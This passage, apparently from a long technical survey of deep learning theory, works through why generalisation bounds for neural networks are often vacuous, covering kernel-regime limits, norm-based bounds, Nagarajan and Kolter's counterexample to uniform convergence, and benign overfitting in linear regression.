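In practice, stopping training early has a similar effect. Hu and colleagues report that a 34-layer residual network (ResNet-34) with early stopping reached 84 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 60 per cent of the training labels were corrupted. Their two methods matched or beat early stopping on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With these methods, validation accuracy rose almost steadily during training instead of falling once the network began to fit wrong labels.

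### What a fixed kernel leaves out

In the kernel regime, the hidden units barely turn, so training only changes how the network combines its initial random features. In ordinary training, hidden units can turn towards directions that matter for the task, which is called feature learning. The measure $y^\top H^{-1}y$ cannot reflect any benefit from feature learning, because $H$ describes the network before training.

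Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, cite CIFAR-10 test accuracies of 96 per cent for a ResNet and 77 per cent for an infinite-width neural tangent kernel. Part of the gap comes from architecture and training methods, because the kernel came from a plainer convolutional network. They also compared methods on an artificial regression task with four inputs, whose target is a squared sum of sine waves multiplied by a cosine. Networks with trained hidden layers did better than their kernel versions, and much better than networks with only the output layer trained.

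The gap is also provable for some tasks. Ji and Telgarsky cite a 2019 result by Allen-Zhu and Li, who constructed a class of functions that a three-layer residual network learns with much lower test error than any kernel method given the same number of examples. Because this holds for every kernel, a better formula for $H$ would not remove the limitation.

Feature learning can help on the XOR problem. Each input has $d$ coordinates equal to $\pm1/\sqrt d$, and the label is $+1$ if the first two coordinates agree and $-1$ if not. The label equals $d\,x_1x_2$, which is $\tfrac d4\big[(x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2\big]$. Arora and colleagues' theorem on learnable functions limits $y^\top H^{-1}y$ to $36d^2$ and the main term to about $8.5\,d/\sqrt n$. For 100 coordinates, the limit on the main term falls below 1 only with more than 720,000 examples.

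A network that finds the two relevant coordinates needs far fewer examples. Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025) proved in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* that a two-layer network can classify XOR perfectly with a number of examples proportional to $d$. The network has a constant width $m$ and squares its hidden values instead of using ReLUs. Training takes about $\log d$ updates of stochastic gradient descent with a step size as large as $m$, which takes the weights out of the kernel regime.

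Allen-Zhu and colleagues moved beyond the kernel regime in a different way, by approximating the network with a quadratic function of the weight changes instead of a linear one. This lets them analyse three-layer networks whose hidden layers interact. Their guarantee compares the trained network with the best smaller network that has smooth activations, which may itself make errors, so wrong labels do not make the guarantee vacuous. However, the guarantee requires a width polynomial in the complexity of the target, and the number of examples needed still grows with the logarithm of the network's size.

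### Faster rates for deep networks

Arora and colleagues' main term shrinks at best like $1/\sqrt n$. *Optimal Rates* proves a bound for networks with $L$ layers that shrinks like $1/n$:

$$\text{average test loss}=\tilde O\left(\frac{L^6}{\gamma^2n}\right),$$

where the average runs over the steps of gradient descent, and $\gamma$ is the margin that the gradients at the random start can achieve. The proof trains all the hidden layers, uses the logistic loss and does not require a positive $\lambda_0$. Apart from the factor $L^6$, the rate is the best possible up to logarithms.

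The faster rate depends on a small training loss. When the logistic loss is near zero, its slope is no larger than its value, so small changes in the network's outputs barely change the loss. Earlier proofs used the maximum slope everywhere.

In an experiment on a noisy version of XOR, a two-layer network of 128 units had a test error of about $0.15\,d^2/n$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Ji and Telgarsky's bound for two-layer networks is $d^2/\sqrt n$ for such data, and the new bound is $d^2/n$. The experiment supports the $d^2/n$ rate, although only on one small artificial problem.

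The bound becomes loose as depth grows, and it holds only for very wide networks. At ten layers, $L^6$ is a million, so the bound is vacuous for samples much smaller than that unless the hidden constants are small. The required width contains the factors $n^3$ and $L^{16}$, whose product is $10^{28}$ for 10,000 examples and ten layers. The conference version stated a required width that grows with $n$ only through powers of $\log n$. The current version adds the factor $n^3$ and leaves open whether the smaller width suffices.

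### Stability bounds for narrower networks

Taheri and colleagues use algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained network changes if one training example is replaced by another. This avoids measuring the complexity of a whole class of networks. If the replacement changes the loss on any new example by at most $\beta$ on average, the expected generalisation gap is at most $\beta$, however many functions the network could represent.

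For deep networks with smooth activations, they obtain a test error of order $e^{O(L)}/(\gamma^2n)$ on noise-free data. The width has to grow only with powers of $\log n$, instead of polynomially in $n$. For noisy labels, they show that gradient descent achieves the best possible rate for the excess risk (the loss above the lowest achievable loss) when the width is polynomial in the problem's parameters.

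The width of these networks is small only in its dependence on $n$. According to the comparison in *Optimal Rates*, it grows like $1/\gamma^{6L+4}$, which gives $10^{22}$ units for $L = 3$ layers and a margin of $\gamma = 0.1$. The bound is also exponential in depth, and it does not apply to the ReLU because the proof requires smooth activations.

### Training at large learning rates

Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, do not assume the kernel regime or its conditions on width, starting weights and step size. They start from the observation that, when gradient descent uses a large learning rate $\eta$, the sharpness of the loss (its largest curvature in any direction) tends to rise until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then stays near that level, called the edge of stability. They bound the generalisation gap of every two-layer ReLU network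 whose sharpness is at most $2/\eta$, whether or not training has converged.

Low sharpness limits a weighted version of the path norm. Each hidden unit's contribution, $|a_j|\,\|u_j\|$, has a weight that depends on the training inputs. All else equal, the weight grows with the square of the share of inputs on which the unit is active, so a unit active on 1 per cent of them counts 2,500 times less than a unit active on half. For inputs of length at most 1 and a mean squared-error loss $\mathcal L$ (with a factor of $\tfrac12$), the weighted norm is at most

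$$\frac1\eta-\frac12+2\sqrt{2\mathcal L}.$$

At $\eta=0.4$ and zero loss this is 2, whatever the width. A larger learning rate gives a smaller limit.

The weights barely penalise a unit that responds to only a few examples, so such units can memorise those examples' labels. How much this matters depends on how easily the units can isolate individual inputs. If the inputs lie in a few flat $k$-dimensional pieces of a much larger space, and are spread evenly over a ball in each piece, then the gap shrinks like $n^{-1/(2k+4)}$. The exponent does not depend on the dimension of the larger space, but the rate is still slow. Halving the bound takes 64 times as much data for lines ($k=1$) and about 17 million times as much for $k=10$.

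If all $n$ inputs have length 1, a single hidden unit with a suitable threshold can separate any one of them from the rest. Liang and colleagues use such units to construct networks with at most $n$ units that fit any labels of $\pm1$ and have a sharpness of at most $1+3/n$. These networks are stable at any learning rate slightly below 2, so stability alone cannot guarantee generalisation on these inputs. Arora and colleagues also assume inputs of length 1, but their hidden units have no thresholds. Without thresholds, and with inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, the generalisation gap shrinks at a rate of about $n^{-1/4}$.

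Experiments by Liang and colleagues support this. They trained networks of 1,000 units on noisy labels with 50-dimensional inputs. When the inputs were uniform on a sphere, the network soon fitted the noise, and its mean squared error against the true function was 1.02, about the same as the noise variance of 1. When the inputs lay on 20 lines, the error was 0.07. On the sphere, most units responded to fewer than 10 per cent of the inputs, while on the lines many responded to between 10 and 40 per cent.

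They also labelled 30,000 MNIST images and 30,000 random Gaussian inputs with the same underlying function. The network quickly fitted the Gaussian data exactly, but on MNIST it resisted overfitting for tens of thousands of steps. MNIST images do not lie exactly on flat pieces, so approximate structure seems to be enough for this effect. Liang and colleagues have not extended the analysis beyond two layers, and they expect it will be difficult to keep such bounds non-vacuous in deep networks.

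## How can a bound without width still be vacuous?

Simple arithmetic shows which factors in a width-free formula make the bound vacuous, and by how much.

### The product of norms

Suppose a network has five layers, each with Frobenius norm 10, and 60,000 training inputs of length 1, as many as in the MNIST training set. Theorem 1 of Golowich and colleagues then gives

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(F)\le\frac{\big(\sqrt{2\ln(2)\cdot5}+1\big)\cdot10^5}{\sqrt{60{,}000}}\approx\frac{3.63\times100{,}000}{245}\approx1{,}480$$

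at any width. The depth contributes a factor of only 3.63, while the norms contribute 100,000. Because the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, bringing it down to 1 would take about 130 billion examples.

The standard theorem doubles this complexity and divides it by the margin threshold $\gamma$. With $\gamma=10$, the complexity term is about 300, and reducing it to 1 would still take about 5 billion examples.

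Without the margin, the bound reaches 1 at a Frobenius norm of about 2.3 per layer. This is very restrictive, since even a layer that passes ten numbers on unchanged has norm $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. Five such layers have a norm product of 316 and a bound of 4.7. The layers don't lengthen any vector, but the Frobenius norm adds up all ten directions in every layer, and the product compounds this five times.

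Measured values can be even larger. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* evaluates Bartlett and colleagues' margin bound on a two-layer network with 400 hidden units, trained on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs. The bound came to 12,557, while random guessing on this task has an error of about 0.5. If the norms and the margin stayed the same, reducing the bound to 1 would take about 630 billion images.

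### Width inside the norms

A randomly initialised layer of $m$ units has a Frobenius norm of about $\sqrt m$. The norm of 10 in the example therefore matches an untrained layer of 100 units, and an untrained layer of 1,024 units has a norm of about 32.

A common initialisation gives each weight a variance of 1 divided by the number of inputs to its layer. In a five-layer network with one output, the first four layers each have a norm of about $\sqrt m$ and the last has a norm of about 1, so the norm product is about $m^2$. The table shows the bound from Theorem 1 for such networks, again with 60,000 inputs of length 1.

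| Width $m$ | Norm of each of the first four layers | Norm product | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 150 |
| 400 | 20 | 160,000 | 2,400 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 2.6 million | 38,000 |
| 6,400 | 80 | 41 million | 610,000 |

Quadrupling the width $m$ multiplies the bound by 16, although $m$ does not appear in the formula. The random network's outputs do not grow. On an MNIST image scaled to length 1, their standard deviation is about 0.009 at every width.

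Subtracting the initial weights removes this contribution, but a bound that measures the change in the $(2,1)$ norm can still grow with the width.

Some bounds also have a minimum that small norms cannot remove. Golowich and colleagues calculated it for the margin bound of Bartlett and colleagues and for its PAC-Bayes version, using the fact that a matrix's Frobenius and $(2,1)$ norms are at least as large as its spectral norm. If the product of the spectral norms times the input length equals the margin, the minimum is $\sqrt{L^3/n}$ for the margin bound and $\sqrt{L^3m/n}$ for the PAC-Bayes version, ignoring constants and logarithms. For five layers of 1,024 units and 60,000 examples, these are 0.05 and 1.46.

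*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) tests how bounds change with width in networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST. It compares a margin bound by Biggs and Guedj, which uses the distance from initialisation, with a new bound. The new bound starts from a PAC-Bayes guarantee for randomly perturbed networks and transfers it to the unperturbed one, with a penalty that depends on how sharply the outputs respond to changes in the weights.

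Both bounds equalled 1, the trivial value, at the true sample size, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared them using a fictitious sample size, which was 100 billion for the comparison across widths. Even the resulting values are optimistic, because the researchers replaced some worst-case quantities with the largest values seen during training.

| Effect of doubling the width | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.05 |
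|---|---|---|
| Biggs and Guedj's bound | +69% | +37% |
| Lemire Paquin and colleagues' bound | +21% | +30% |
| Test error | −3% | −7% |

To find the source of the growth, they held the bound's two free parameters fixed and fitted each part separately. The part that measures sensitivity to the weights grew like $m^{0.23}$. Without its weight-norm factor, it grew like $m^{0.11}$, so the weight norm accounts for about half of the exponent.

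### Sample size inside the norms

The calculation that gave 130 billion examples assumed that the norms stay fixed as the sample grows, but in trained networks they usually do not. In the earlier linear example, for instance, the shortest weight vector that fits $n$ perpendicular inputs with margin $\gamma$ has length $\gamma\sqrt n$, and its growth exactly cancels the $1/\sqrt n$ in the bound.

Nagarajan and Kolter measured the effect in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They trained five-layer fully connected networks of width 1,024 on 128 to 32,768 MNIST images. They used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, and stopped when the network classified 99 per cent of the training images with a margin of at least 10. This rule gives every sample size the same margin, so differences in the bounds come from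 the weights.

The test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$. Over the same range, the distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$. Nagarajan and Kolter evaluated Bartlett and colleagues' margin bound and its PAC-Bayes version, without logarithmic factors. Both grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, with values from roughly 10,000 to a few hundred thousand. Ten times as much data therefore cut the test error by 63 per cent and made the bounds almost five times larger.

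Both bounds divide by $\sqrt n$, so their numerators must have grown at least like $n^{1.18}$. For the bounds to shrink as fast as the test error, the numerators could have grown no faster than $n^{0.07}$. Parameter-counting bounds are vacuous, but they scale better with $n$, shrinking like $1/\sqrt n$ for a fixed network.

Nagarajan and Kolter repeated the measurement in other settings, all on MNIST.

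| Setting | Bounds change like | Effect of ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Width 1,024, batch size 1 | at least $n^{0.68}$ | at least 4.8 times larger |
| Same, with the median margin as $\gamma$ | at least $n^{0.48}$ | at least 3.0 times larger |
| Width 128, batch size 1 | at least $n^{0.94}$ | at least 8.7 times larger |
| Width 2,000, batch size 1 | at least $n^{0.79}$ | at least 6.2 times larger |
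| Width 1,024, batch size 32 | $n^{-0.23}$ | 41% smaller |

If the threshold is the median margin, the margin loss alone is about 0.5, because half the training examples fall below the threshold.

The results are much milder for batches of 32, where the bounds fell with $n$, but with an exponent only about half that of the test error, which scaled as $n^{-0.44}$. At a fixed 16,384 examples, larger batches reduced the bounds by about two orders of magnitude while the test error rose slightly. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that the noisier updates from small batches carry the weights further from their starting point without hurting predictions. The bounds grow with that distance.

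With the squared loss, the distance from initialisation still grew like $n^{0.35}$ and the test error fell like $n^{-0.38}$, so the growth is not peculiar to the cross-entropy loss, which pushes the weights to grow without limit. Belkin and colleagues had earlier seen norms grow with the sample size in kernel methods and attributed this to label noise, but noise does not explain the growth here because the MNIST networks learned from the true labels.

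Measuring distance from a better reference point would not help either. Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same starting weights on two independent samples, and the distance between the trained networks grew with $n$ about as fast as their distance from initialisation. If the two networks are far apart, no single point chosen before training can be close to both.

They also considered whether the margins could explain the growth. A network could learn a simple boundary between the classes and then raise its scores sharply in tiny regions around the training images. Its test error would stay low, but a margin bound would have to be at least as large as the gap between the average training and test margins, divided by $\gamma$. They found that deep networks do this only to a limited extent, so this behaviour cannot fully account for the growth. They blame uniform convergence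 itself, and support this with a theorem about simpler models.

Recent experiments do not show how general the growth with $n$ is. Lei and Xie, whose bound stayed below 1, varied the width but not the number of examples. Lemire Paquin and colleagues varied the batch size, using batches in the hundreds and thousands and a fictitious sample size of 6 billion. In their experiments, Biggs and Guedj's bound fell by 27 or 42 per cent for each tenfold increase in batch size, depending on the learning rate, while the test error fell by about 6 per cent. The effect in 2019 was in the same direction but far larger. Lemire Paquin and colleagues' own bound rose by about 20 per cent at the lower learning rate and fell by about 30 per cent at the higher one.

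### Loose even with constant norms

A bound can also shrink with $n$ and still be far too large. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* gives an example with only two possible inputs, which are perpendicular and equally likely, each with a fixed label. A network that has fitted both makes no errors, so it can fail only if all $n$ training examples are the same input. This has probability $2^{1-n}$, and the true generalisation gap is of order $2^{-n}$.

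Weight-norm bounds in the style of Arora and colleagues shrink only like $1/\sqrt n$ here. Once both inputs have appeared in the sample, the squared distance from initialisation is 4 for labels of $\pm1$, as in the earlier example with two perpendicular inputs. The main term of the bound is then $\sqrt{8/n}$, which is 0.28 for 100 examples, while the probability that 100 examples miss one of the inputs is about $10^{-30}$.

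The bound is loose because it has to cover every function within that distance of the starting point, not because of the width or the norms. Some of those functions fit the training data badly, and for them the gap can be of order $1/\sqrt n$. Bounds based on mutual information, which measures how much information the trained weights contain about the sample, give $1/n$ on this problem, still far above $2^{-n}$.

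### Replacing size with distances between examples

Bapu, Chen and colleagues avoid hypothesis classes in *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks*. Their bound depends on the distance from each test example to the nearest training example instead of the size of the network.

Suppose that the network $f$ fits every training example exactly. Write $W_1$ for its first weight matrix, $g$ for the rest of the network, and $\mathrm{Lip}(g)$ for the largest factor by which $g$ can stretch a difference. For a test example $(\tilde x,\tilde y)$ and any training example $(x_i,y_i)$, the triangle inequality gives

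$$\|f(\tilde x)-\tilde y\|\le\mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\|W_1(\tilde x-x_i)\|+\|\tilde y-y_i\|.$$

Choosing the best training example for each test example and averaging the squares gives

$$\text{test error}\le\max\{1,\mathrm{Lip}(g)\}^2\cdot\operatorname*{average}_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)}\;\min_i\big(\|W_1(\tilde x-x_i)\|+\|\tilde y-y_i\|\big)^2.$$

Neither the width nor the depth appears in the formula, and the test data need not come from the same distribution as the training data. But the formula uses the test inputs and labels, so it cannot predict the error before someone collects a test set. In experiments, Bapu and colleagues replace $\mathrm{Lip}(g)$ with the product of the later layers' spectral norms, which can again be large.

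They remove that product only for a network whose weights they set by hand, without gradient descent. The number of training examples must not exceed the input dimension, and no layer may be wider than the one before it. The first layer solves a linear regression that fits the labels exactly. Each later layer copies its input, so $\mathrm{Lip}(g)=1$ and the architecture is irrelevant.

The bound for this network is almost a restatement of its test error. Since $W_1x_i$ equals the label $y_i$ on every training example, the distance $\|W_1(\tilde x-x_i)\|$ is $\|W_1\tilde x-y_i\|$. If every class appears in the training set, the minimum always falls on an example with the correct label, and the bound equals the squared test error of the linear regression. The network's error is slightly lower because its ReLUs replace negative scores with zero and the labels are 0s and 1s.

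Bapu and colleagues tested the bound on MNIST, using networks with one hidden layer of 784 units and a fixed set of 20 test images. For 20 to 200 training images, the bound was on average 1.22 times the test error of the constructed network, which is the "22% margin" in their abstract. For networks trained in the ordinary way from random weights, the bound was on average 34.5 times the test error, and always at least 29 times.

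In this experiment, a network that outputs zero for every class has a squared error of 1, so a useful bound must be below that. The bound for the constructed network is below 1 whenever the network's own error is below about 0.7. For the ordinary networks, the bound is below 1 only if the test error is below about 0.034. Every misclassified image has a squared error of at least 0.5, because a wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. Two mistakes among the 20 test images would bring the average to at least 0.05, so the network could make at most one. That is unlikely with 200 training digits or fewer, so the bound is almost certainly vacuous for ordinary training.

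### A checklist for size-independent claims

- Calculate every norm in the formula for a random matrix at two widths. If the norm changes, the bound depends on the width.
- Put in the real number of examples, with all constants and logarithms. This is not always possible: *Bound to Disagree* (2026) lists several well-known norm-based bounds that nobody can compute because they contain unknown universal constants.
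- Compare the result with the error of a trivial predictor, which is 0.5 for two balanced classes and 0.9 for ten. Check whether the number limits the test error or only the generalisation gap.
- Look for conditions outside the formula, such as a minimum width or a tiny learning rate. According to Nagarajan and Kolter, the guarantee by Allen-Zhu and colleagues requires a learning rate inversely proportional to the width and shrinks only like $n^{-0.16}$, so halving it takes about 76 times as much data.
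- Find out which network the guarantee covers. It may be a compressed, randomised or hand-built one instead of the one that training produced.
- Check whether the experiments varied the number of examples and the batch size as well as the width.
- Check whether the formula uses test data. If it does, it can help to explain an error but cannot forecast it.

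## Is the looseness built into uniform convergence?

Nearly all the norm-based bounds so far rely on uniform convergence. They might perform poorly because their hypothesis classes are too large, which better theorems could fix, or because of uniform convergence itself. Nagarajan and Kolter argue against uniform convergence using learning problems in which every bound of the usual kind is close to 1, although the trained classifier almost never makes a mistake.

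### The smallest class that still gives a guarantee

Let $f_S$ be the classifier that a learner returns from the sample $S$, with any random choices in training fixed in advance. Someone who knew the learner and the data distribution perfectly could discard every function that training never returns. Nagarajan and Kolter take this idea to its limit. They choose a collection $\mathcal T$ of typical samples, with total probability at least $1-\delta$, and keep only the classifiers that the learner returns on those samples. The tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound is

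$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{alg}}=\min_{\mathcal T}\;\sup_{S,S'\in\mathcal T}\big|\mathrm{err}(f_S)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{S'}(f_S)\big|,$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{S'}(f)$ is the error of $f$ on the sample $S'$. A smaller class would leave out classifiers that training does return, so every other bound on the absolute gap is at least this large. The formula compares $f_S$ with every typical sample, not only with the one that produced it, and the counterexample relies on this.

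### A linear classifier that memorises noise

Each input in the example has two parts. The signal part is $2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise part $z$ has $d$ independent Gaussian coordinates with variance $32/d$, so its squared length is about 32. The learner starts a linear classifier at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example. The weights on the signal and noise parts become

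$$w_{\text{signal}}=2nu,\qquad w_{\text{noise}}=\sum_{i=1}^n y_iz_i.$$

The signal contributes $2nu\cdot2yu=4y$ to the output on any input. On a new input, the noise contributes zero on average, with a standard deviation of about $32\sqrt{n/d}$, which is 1.0 for 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates. The classifier therefore makes about 4 mistakes per 100,000 new inputs. On a training input, $w_{\text{noise}}$ contains $y_iz_i$, which adds about $32y_i$ to the output.

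Reversing the sign of every noise part in the training sample, while keeping the signals and labels, gives a second sample. It is exactly as likely as the first because the Gaussian distribution is symmetric. But on this second sample the memorised term contributes $-32y_i$, and the classifier gets every example wrong.

| Input | Signal times label | Noise times label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | 4 ± 1, almost always right |
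| Training example | 4 | 32 ± 1 | 36 ± 1, right |
| Training example with noise negated | 4 | −32 ± 1 | −28 ± 1, wrong |

If $\delta\le1/4$, the collection $\mathcal T$ must contain one of these bad samples. A random sample falls outside $\mathcal T$ with probability at most $\delta$. The negated sample has the same distribution, so the same bound applies to it, and both are in $\mathcal T$ with probability at least one half. With probability close to 1, the classifier also has true error near 0 and error 1 on the negated sample. So for some sample, both it and its negation are in $\mathcal T$ and the classifier has these errors.

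Theorem 3.1 of Nagarajan and Kolter states that, for any $\varepsilon>0$, if $d$ is at least of order $n\ln(n/\delta)$ and $n\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, the generalisation gap is at most $\varepsilon$ but $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{alg}}$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$. Discarding a share $\delta$ of the samples doesn't avoid this lower bound, because each classifier has a different bad sample and the same samples must be discarded for every classifier.

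The usual norm-based bound fails here for the same reason as in the MNIST measurements. The weight vector has length about $6\sqrt n$, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the training margin is about 36. The complexity term $2MB/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ therefore stays at about 1.9 as the number of examples grows.

Setting $w_{\text{noise}}$ to zero would leave a classifier with only a few weights and a small parameter-counting bound. According to Nagarajan and Kolter, no uniform convergence bound for this simpler classifier extends to the original one. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which usually take a one-sided form, are nearly vacuous in these examples.

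### What the theorem covers

Nagarajan and Kolter also tested a neural network, on a task without special noise coordinates. The two classes lie on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on $n$ examples, with $n$ between 4,096 and 65,536, and its test error fell like $n^{-0.5}$. To build the bad sample, they moved each training point to the other sphere and flipped its label. This new sample has the same distribution as the training sample, yet the network misclassified all of it.

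Unlike this second example, which relies on a trained network, a third has a formula for its weights. It is an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and frozen hidden weights. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that stochastic gradient descent on real tasks also finds decision boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities around the training points.

The theorem does not establish that conjecture. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) overstates the result by crediting Nagarajan and Kolter with proving that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning. The reason it gives, that such sets contain models that memorise random noise, is closer to Zhang and colleagues' argument from random labels. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, every classifier in the class can have a test error below $\varepsilon$.

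Nagarajan and Kolter also note that uniform convergence may still work for gradient descent with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. Their argument applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the absolute difference between true and training error.

Bartlett and Long consider this last restriction important. To guarantee that a classifier is accurate, it is enough to show that inaccurate functions rarely fit the training data well. The counterexample instead uses an accurate function that does badly on one particular sample.

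Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) point out in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* that no counterexample of this kind can exist for one-sided bounds. In the class of all outputs whose true error is at most $\varepsilon$, the true error minus the training error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every member on every sample. This bound is circular, since defining the class requires knowing the true errors, but it shows that one-sided uniform convergence has not failed mathematically. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the same point. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing proofs control the two-sided gap, and that making them purely one-sided is not easy.

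### Overfitting that does no harm

The main replies concern linear regression with noisy labels, where theorists can calculate the error exactly. Suppose $y=w^*\cdot x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, so even the perfect predictor has a squared error of $\sigma^2$. With more input coordinates than examples, many weight vectors fit every noisy label exactly. Gradient descent started from zero finds the shortest of them, called the minimum-norm interpolator.

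Overfitting is benign if this interpolator predicts almost as well as $w^*$ despite fitting all the noise. Zhou and colleagues use a "junk features" model in which this happens. The inputs have a few signal features with variance 1 and a very large number $q$ of irrelevant ones, each with variance $\lambda/q$. The junk parts of any two inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the interpolator can fit each label's noise along the junk part of that example with little effect on its predictions for new inputs.

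As $q$ grows, the weights on the signal features approach those of ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$. The error approaches $\sigma^2$ if $\lambda$ grows more slowly than $n$.

For general Gaussian-like inputs, the condition depends on the variances $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\cdots$ of the inputs along their principal directions. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, proved that fitting the noise adds an error of order

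$$\sigma^2\left(\frac kn+\frac n{R_k}\right),\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\mu_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i^2},$$

up to constant factors in both directions. The number $k$ separates the few high-variance directions from the rest, and $R_k$ is the effective number of low-variance directions, which equals their actual number if their variances are equal. With 10 signal features, 1,000 examples and 100,000 junk features, the expression is $0.02\,\sigma^2$. With only 2,000 junk features it is $0.51\,\sigma^2$. Benign overfitting therefore requires far more unimportant directions than examples. The total variance must also be small compared with $n$, so that the signal is not distorted.

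The result is sensitive to its assumptions. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that the minimum-norm interpolator is generally not optimal unless the linear model is correct, even when the input variances are suitable. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) describes the theory as far less developed outside this setting, even for linear classification.

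### Replacing the predictor with a surrogate

Two-sided uniform convergence also fails for benign overfitting. Suppose there are no signal features, so the labels are pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Weights trained to interpolate a copy of the sample with the sign of every junk feature flipped predict $-y_i$ on each original input. Their average squared error on the original sample is therefore about $4\sigma^2$, while their true error is close to $\sigma^2$, a gap of about $3\sigma^2$. Zhou and colleagues extended this calculation to many interpolating algorithms.

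Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, respond by applying uniform convergence to a different predictor. For a trained predictor $f$ and a surrogate $g$, write $\mathcal L$ for the true loss and $\widehat{\mathcal L}$ for the training loss. Then

$$\mathcal L(f)-\widehat{\mathcal L}(f)=\big[\mathcal L(f)-\mathcal L(g)\big]+\big[\mathcal L(g)-\widehat{\mathcal L}(g)\big]+\big[\widehat{\mathcal L}(g)-\widehat{\mathcal L}(f)\big].$$

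The surrogate should perform much like $f$ on new data but come from a class with a small uniform gap. Only the middle bracket uses uniform convergence. For linear regression, the surrogate is the minimum-norm fit to the training labels with the noise removed. It cannot be computed from real data, but the proof only requires that it exist. Under the benign conditions, the uniform gap for these surrogates vanishes and the third bracket approaches $\sigma^2$. A result of Bartlett and colleagues controls the first bracket.

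Without label noise, the surrogate can come from forgetting part of the training data. Negrea and colleagues give an example with inputs of $d$ random bits, labelled by whether the 1s outnumber the 0s. Their learner errs only when the test input is a training input with every bit flipped. It makes almost no mistakes on new data but mislabels every input in the flipped training sample, so the two-sided uniform gap is close to 1.

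The surrogate redraws the first $k$ bits of every training input at random and averages the resulting classifiers. This leaves the average true error unchanged, because the redrawn data have the same distribution as the original. The sample of opposites now causes mistakes only when $k$ random bits match, which has probability $2^{-k}$. For 100-bit inputs and 1,000 examples, the bound on the expected gap is 0.014 with $k = 20$ and about 0.00001 with $k = 30$.

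The method needs a well-chosen surrogate, because one that discards no information about the training data is the original learner, and one that discards all of it is a single average classifier. Uniform convergence holds trivially for that classifier, but bounding its training loss is as hard as the original problem.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, object that the surrogate argument for regression does not show that the interpolator generalises because its norm is small. The argument also gives no prediction for interpolators whose norm is slightly above the minimum.

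### Requiring zero training error

Zhou and colleagues keep the original predictor and restrict the class to weight vectors that fit the training sample exactly, which excludes the troublesome functions with low true error and high training error. The restricted class depends on the sample, but learning theorists have used such restrictions for noise-free problems since Vapnik's and Leslie Valiant's work in the 1980s.

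In the junk-features model, the result depends strongly on the choice of class. The table gives the largest gap between true and training loss for each class, as the number of junk features goes to infinity first and then the number of examples. The minimum-norm interpolator has a gap of $\sigma^2$ because its training loss is zero.

| Class of weight vectors | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| No longer than the minimum-norm interpolator | Grows without limit |
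| Outputs of the interpolating algorithm on typical samples | At least $3\sigma^2$ |
| No longer than the minimum-norm interpolator, with zero training error | $\sigma^2$ |
| At most 10 per cent longer, with zero training error | $1.21\sigma^2$ |

The top two rows show two-sided gaps. Zhou and colleagues expected the norm ball in the top row to fail for one-sided bounds too, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* treats it as failing for both kinds. In this model, a small norm and a perfect fit are enough only in combination.

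The constants matter because the aim is to show that the predictor's error approaches $\sigma^2$, the best possible error, and a bound that is too large by a factor of 2 cannot show this. An earlier general result by Srebro and colleagues had the right form, but it included a factor of $200{,}000\ln^3n$.

Koehler and colleagues proved a sharp version for all Gaussian inputs. Let $T$ be the average squared length of an input. With high probability, every $w$ with $\|w\|\le B$ and zero training error satisfies

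$$\mathcal L(w)\le(1+\text{small})\,\frac{B^2T}n,$$

provided that $B\ge\|w^*\|$. The main term is the square of the quantity $MB/\sqrt n$ that bounded the Rademacher complexity of linear predictors, with the norm cap now called $B$ and the input length $\sqrt T$. A refined version uses only the low-variance directions and replaces $T$ by their total variance $T_2$.

They also bounded the length of the shortest interpolator by roughly $\|w^*\|+\sigma\sqrt{n/T_2}$. The term with $\sigma$ is the extra length needed to fit the noise. Substituting this length for $B$ gives

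$$\mathcal L(\hat w)\lesssim\Big(\sigma+\|w^*\|\sqrt{T_2/n}\Big)^2.$$

The norm grows like $\sqrt n$, but this no longer loosens the bound, because the growth contributes exactly the unavoidable error $\sigma^2$. If $\sigma=\|w^*\|=1$, $T_2=10$ and there are 100,000 examples, the right-hand side is about 1.02.

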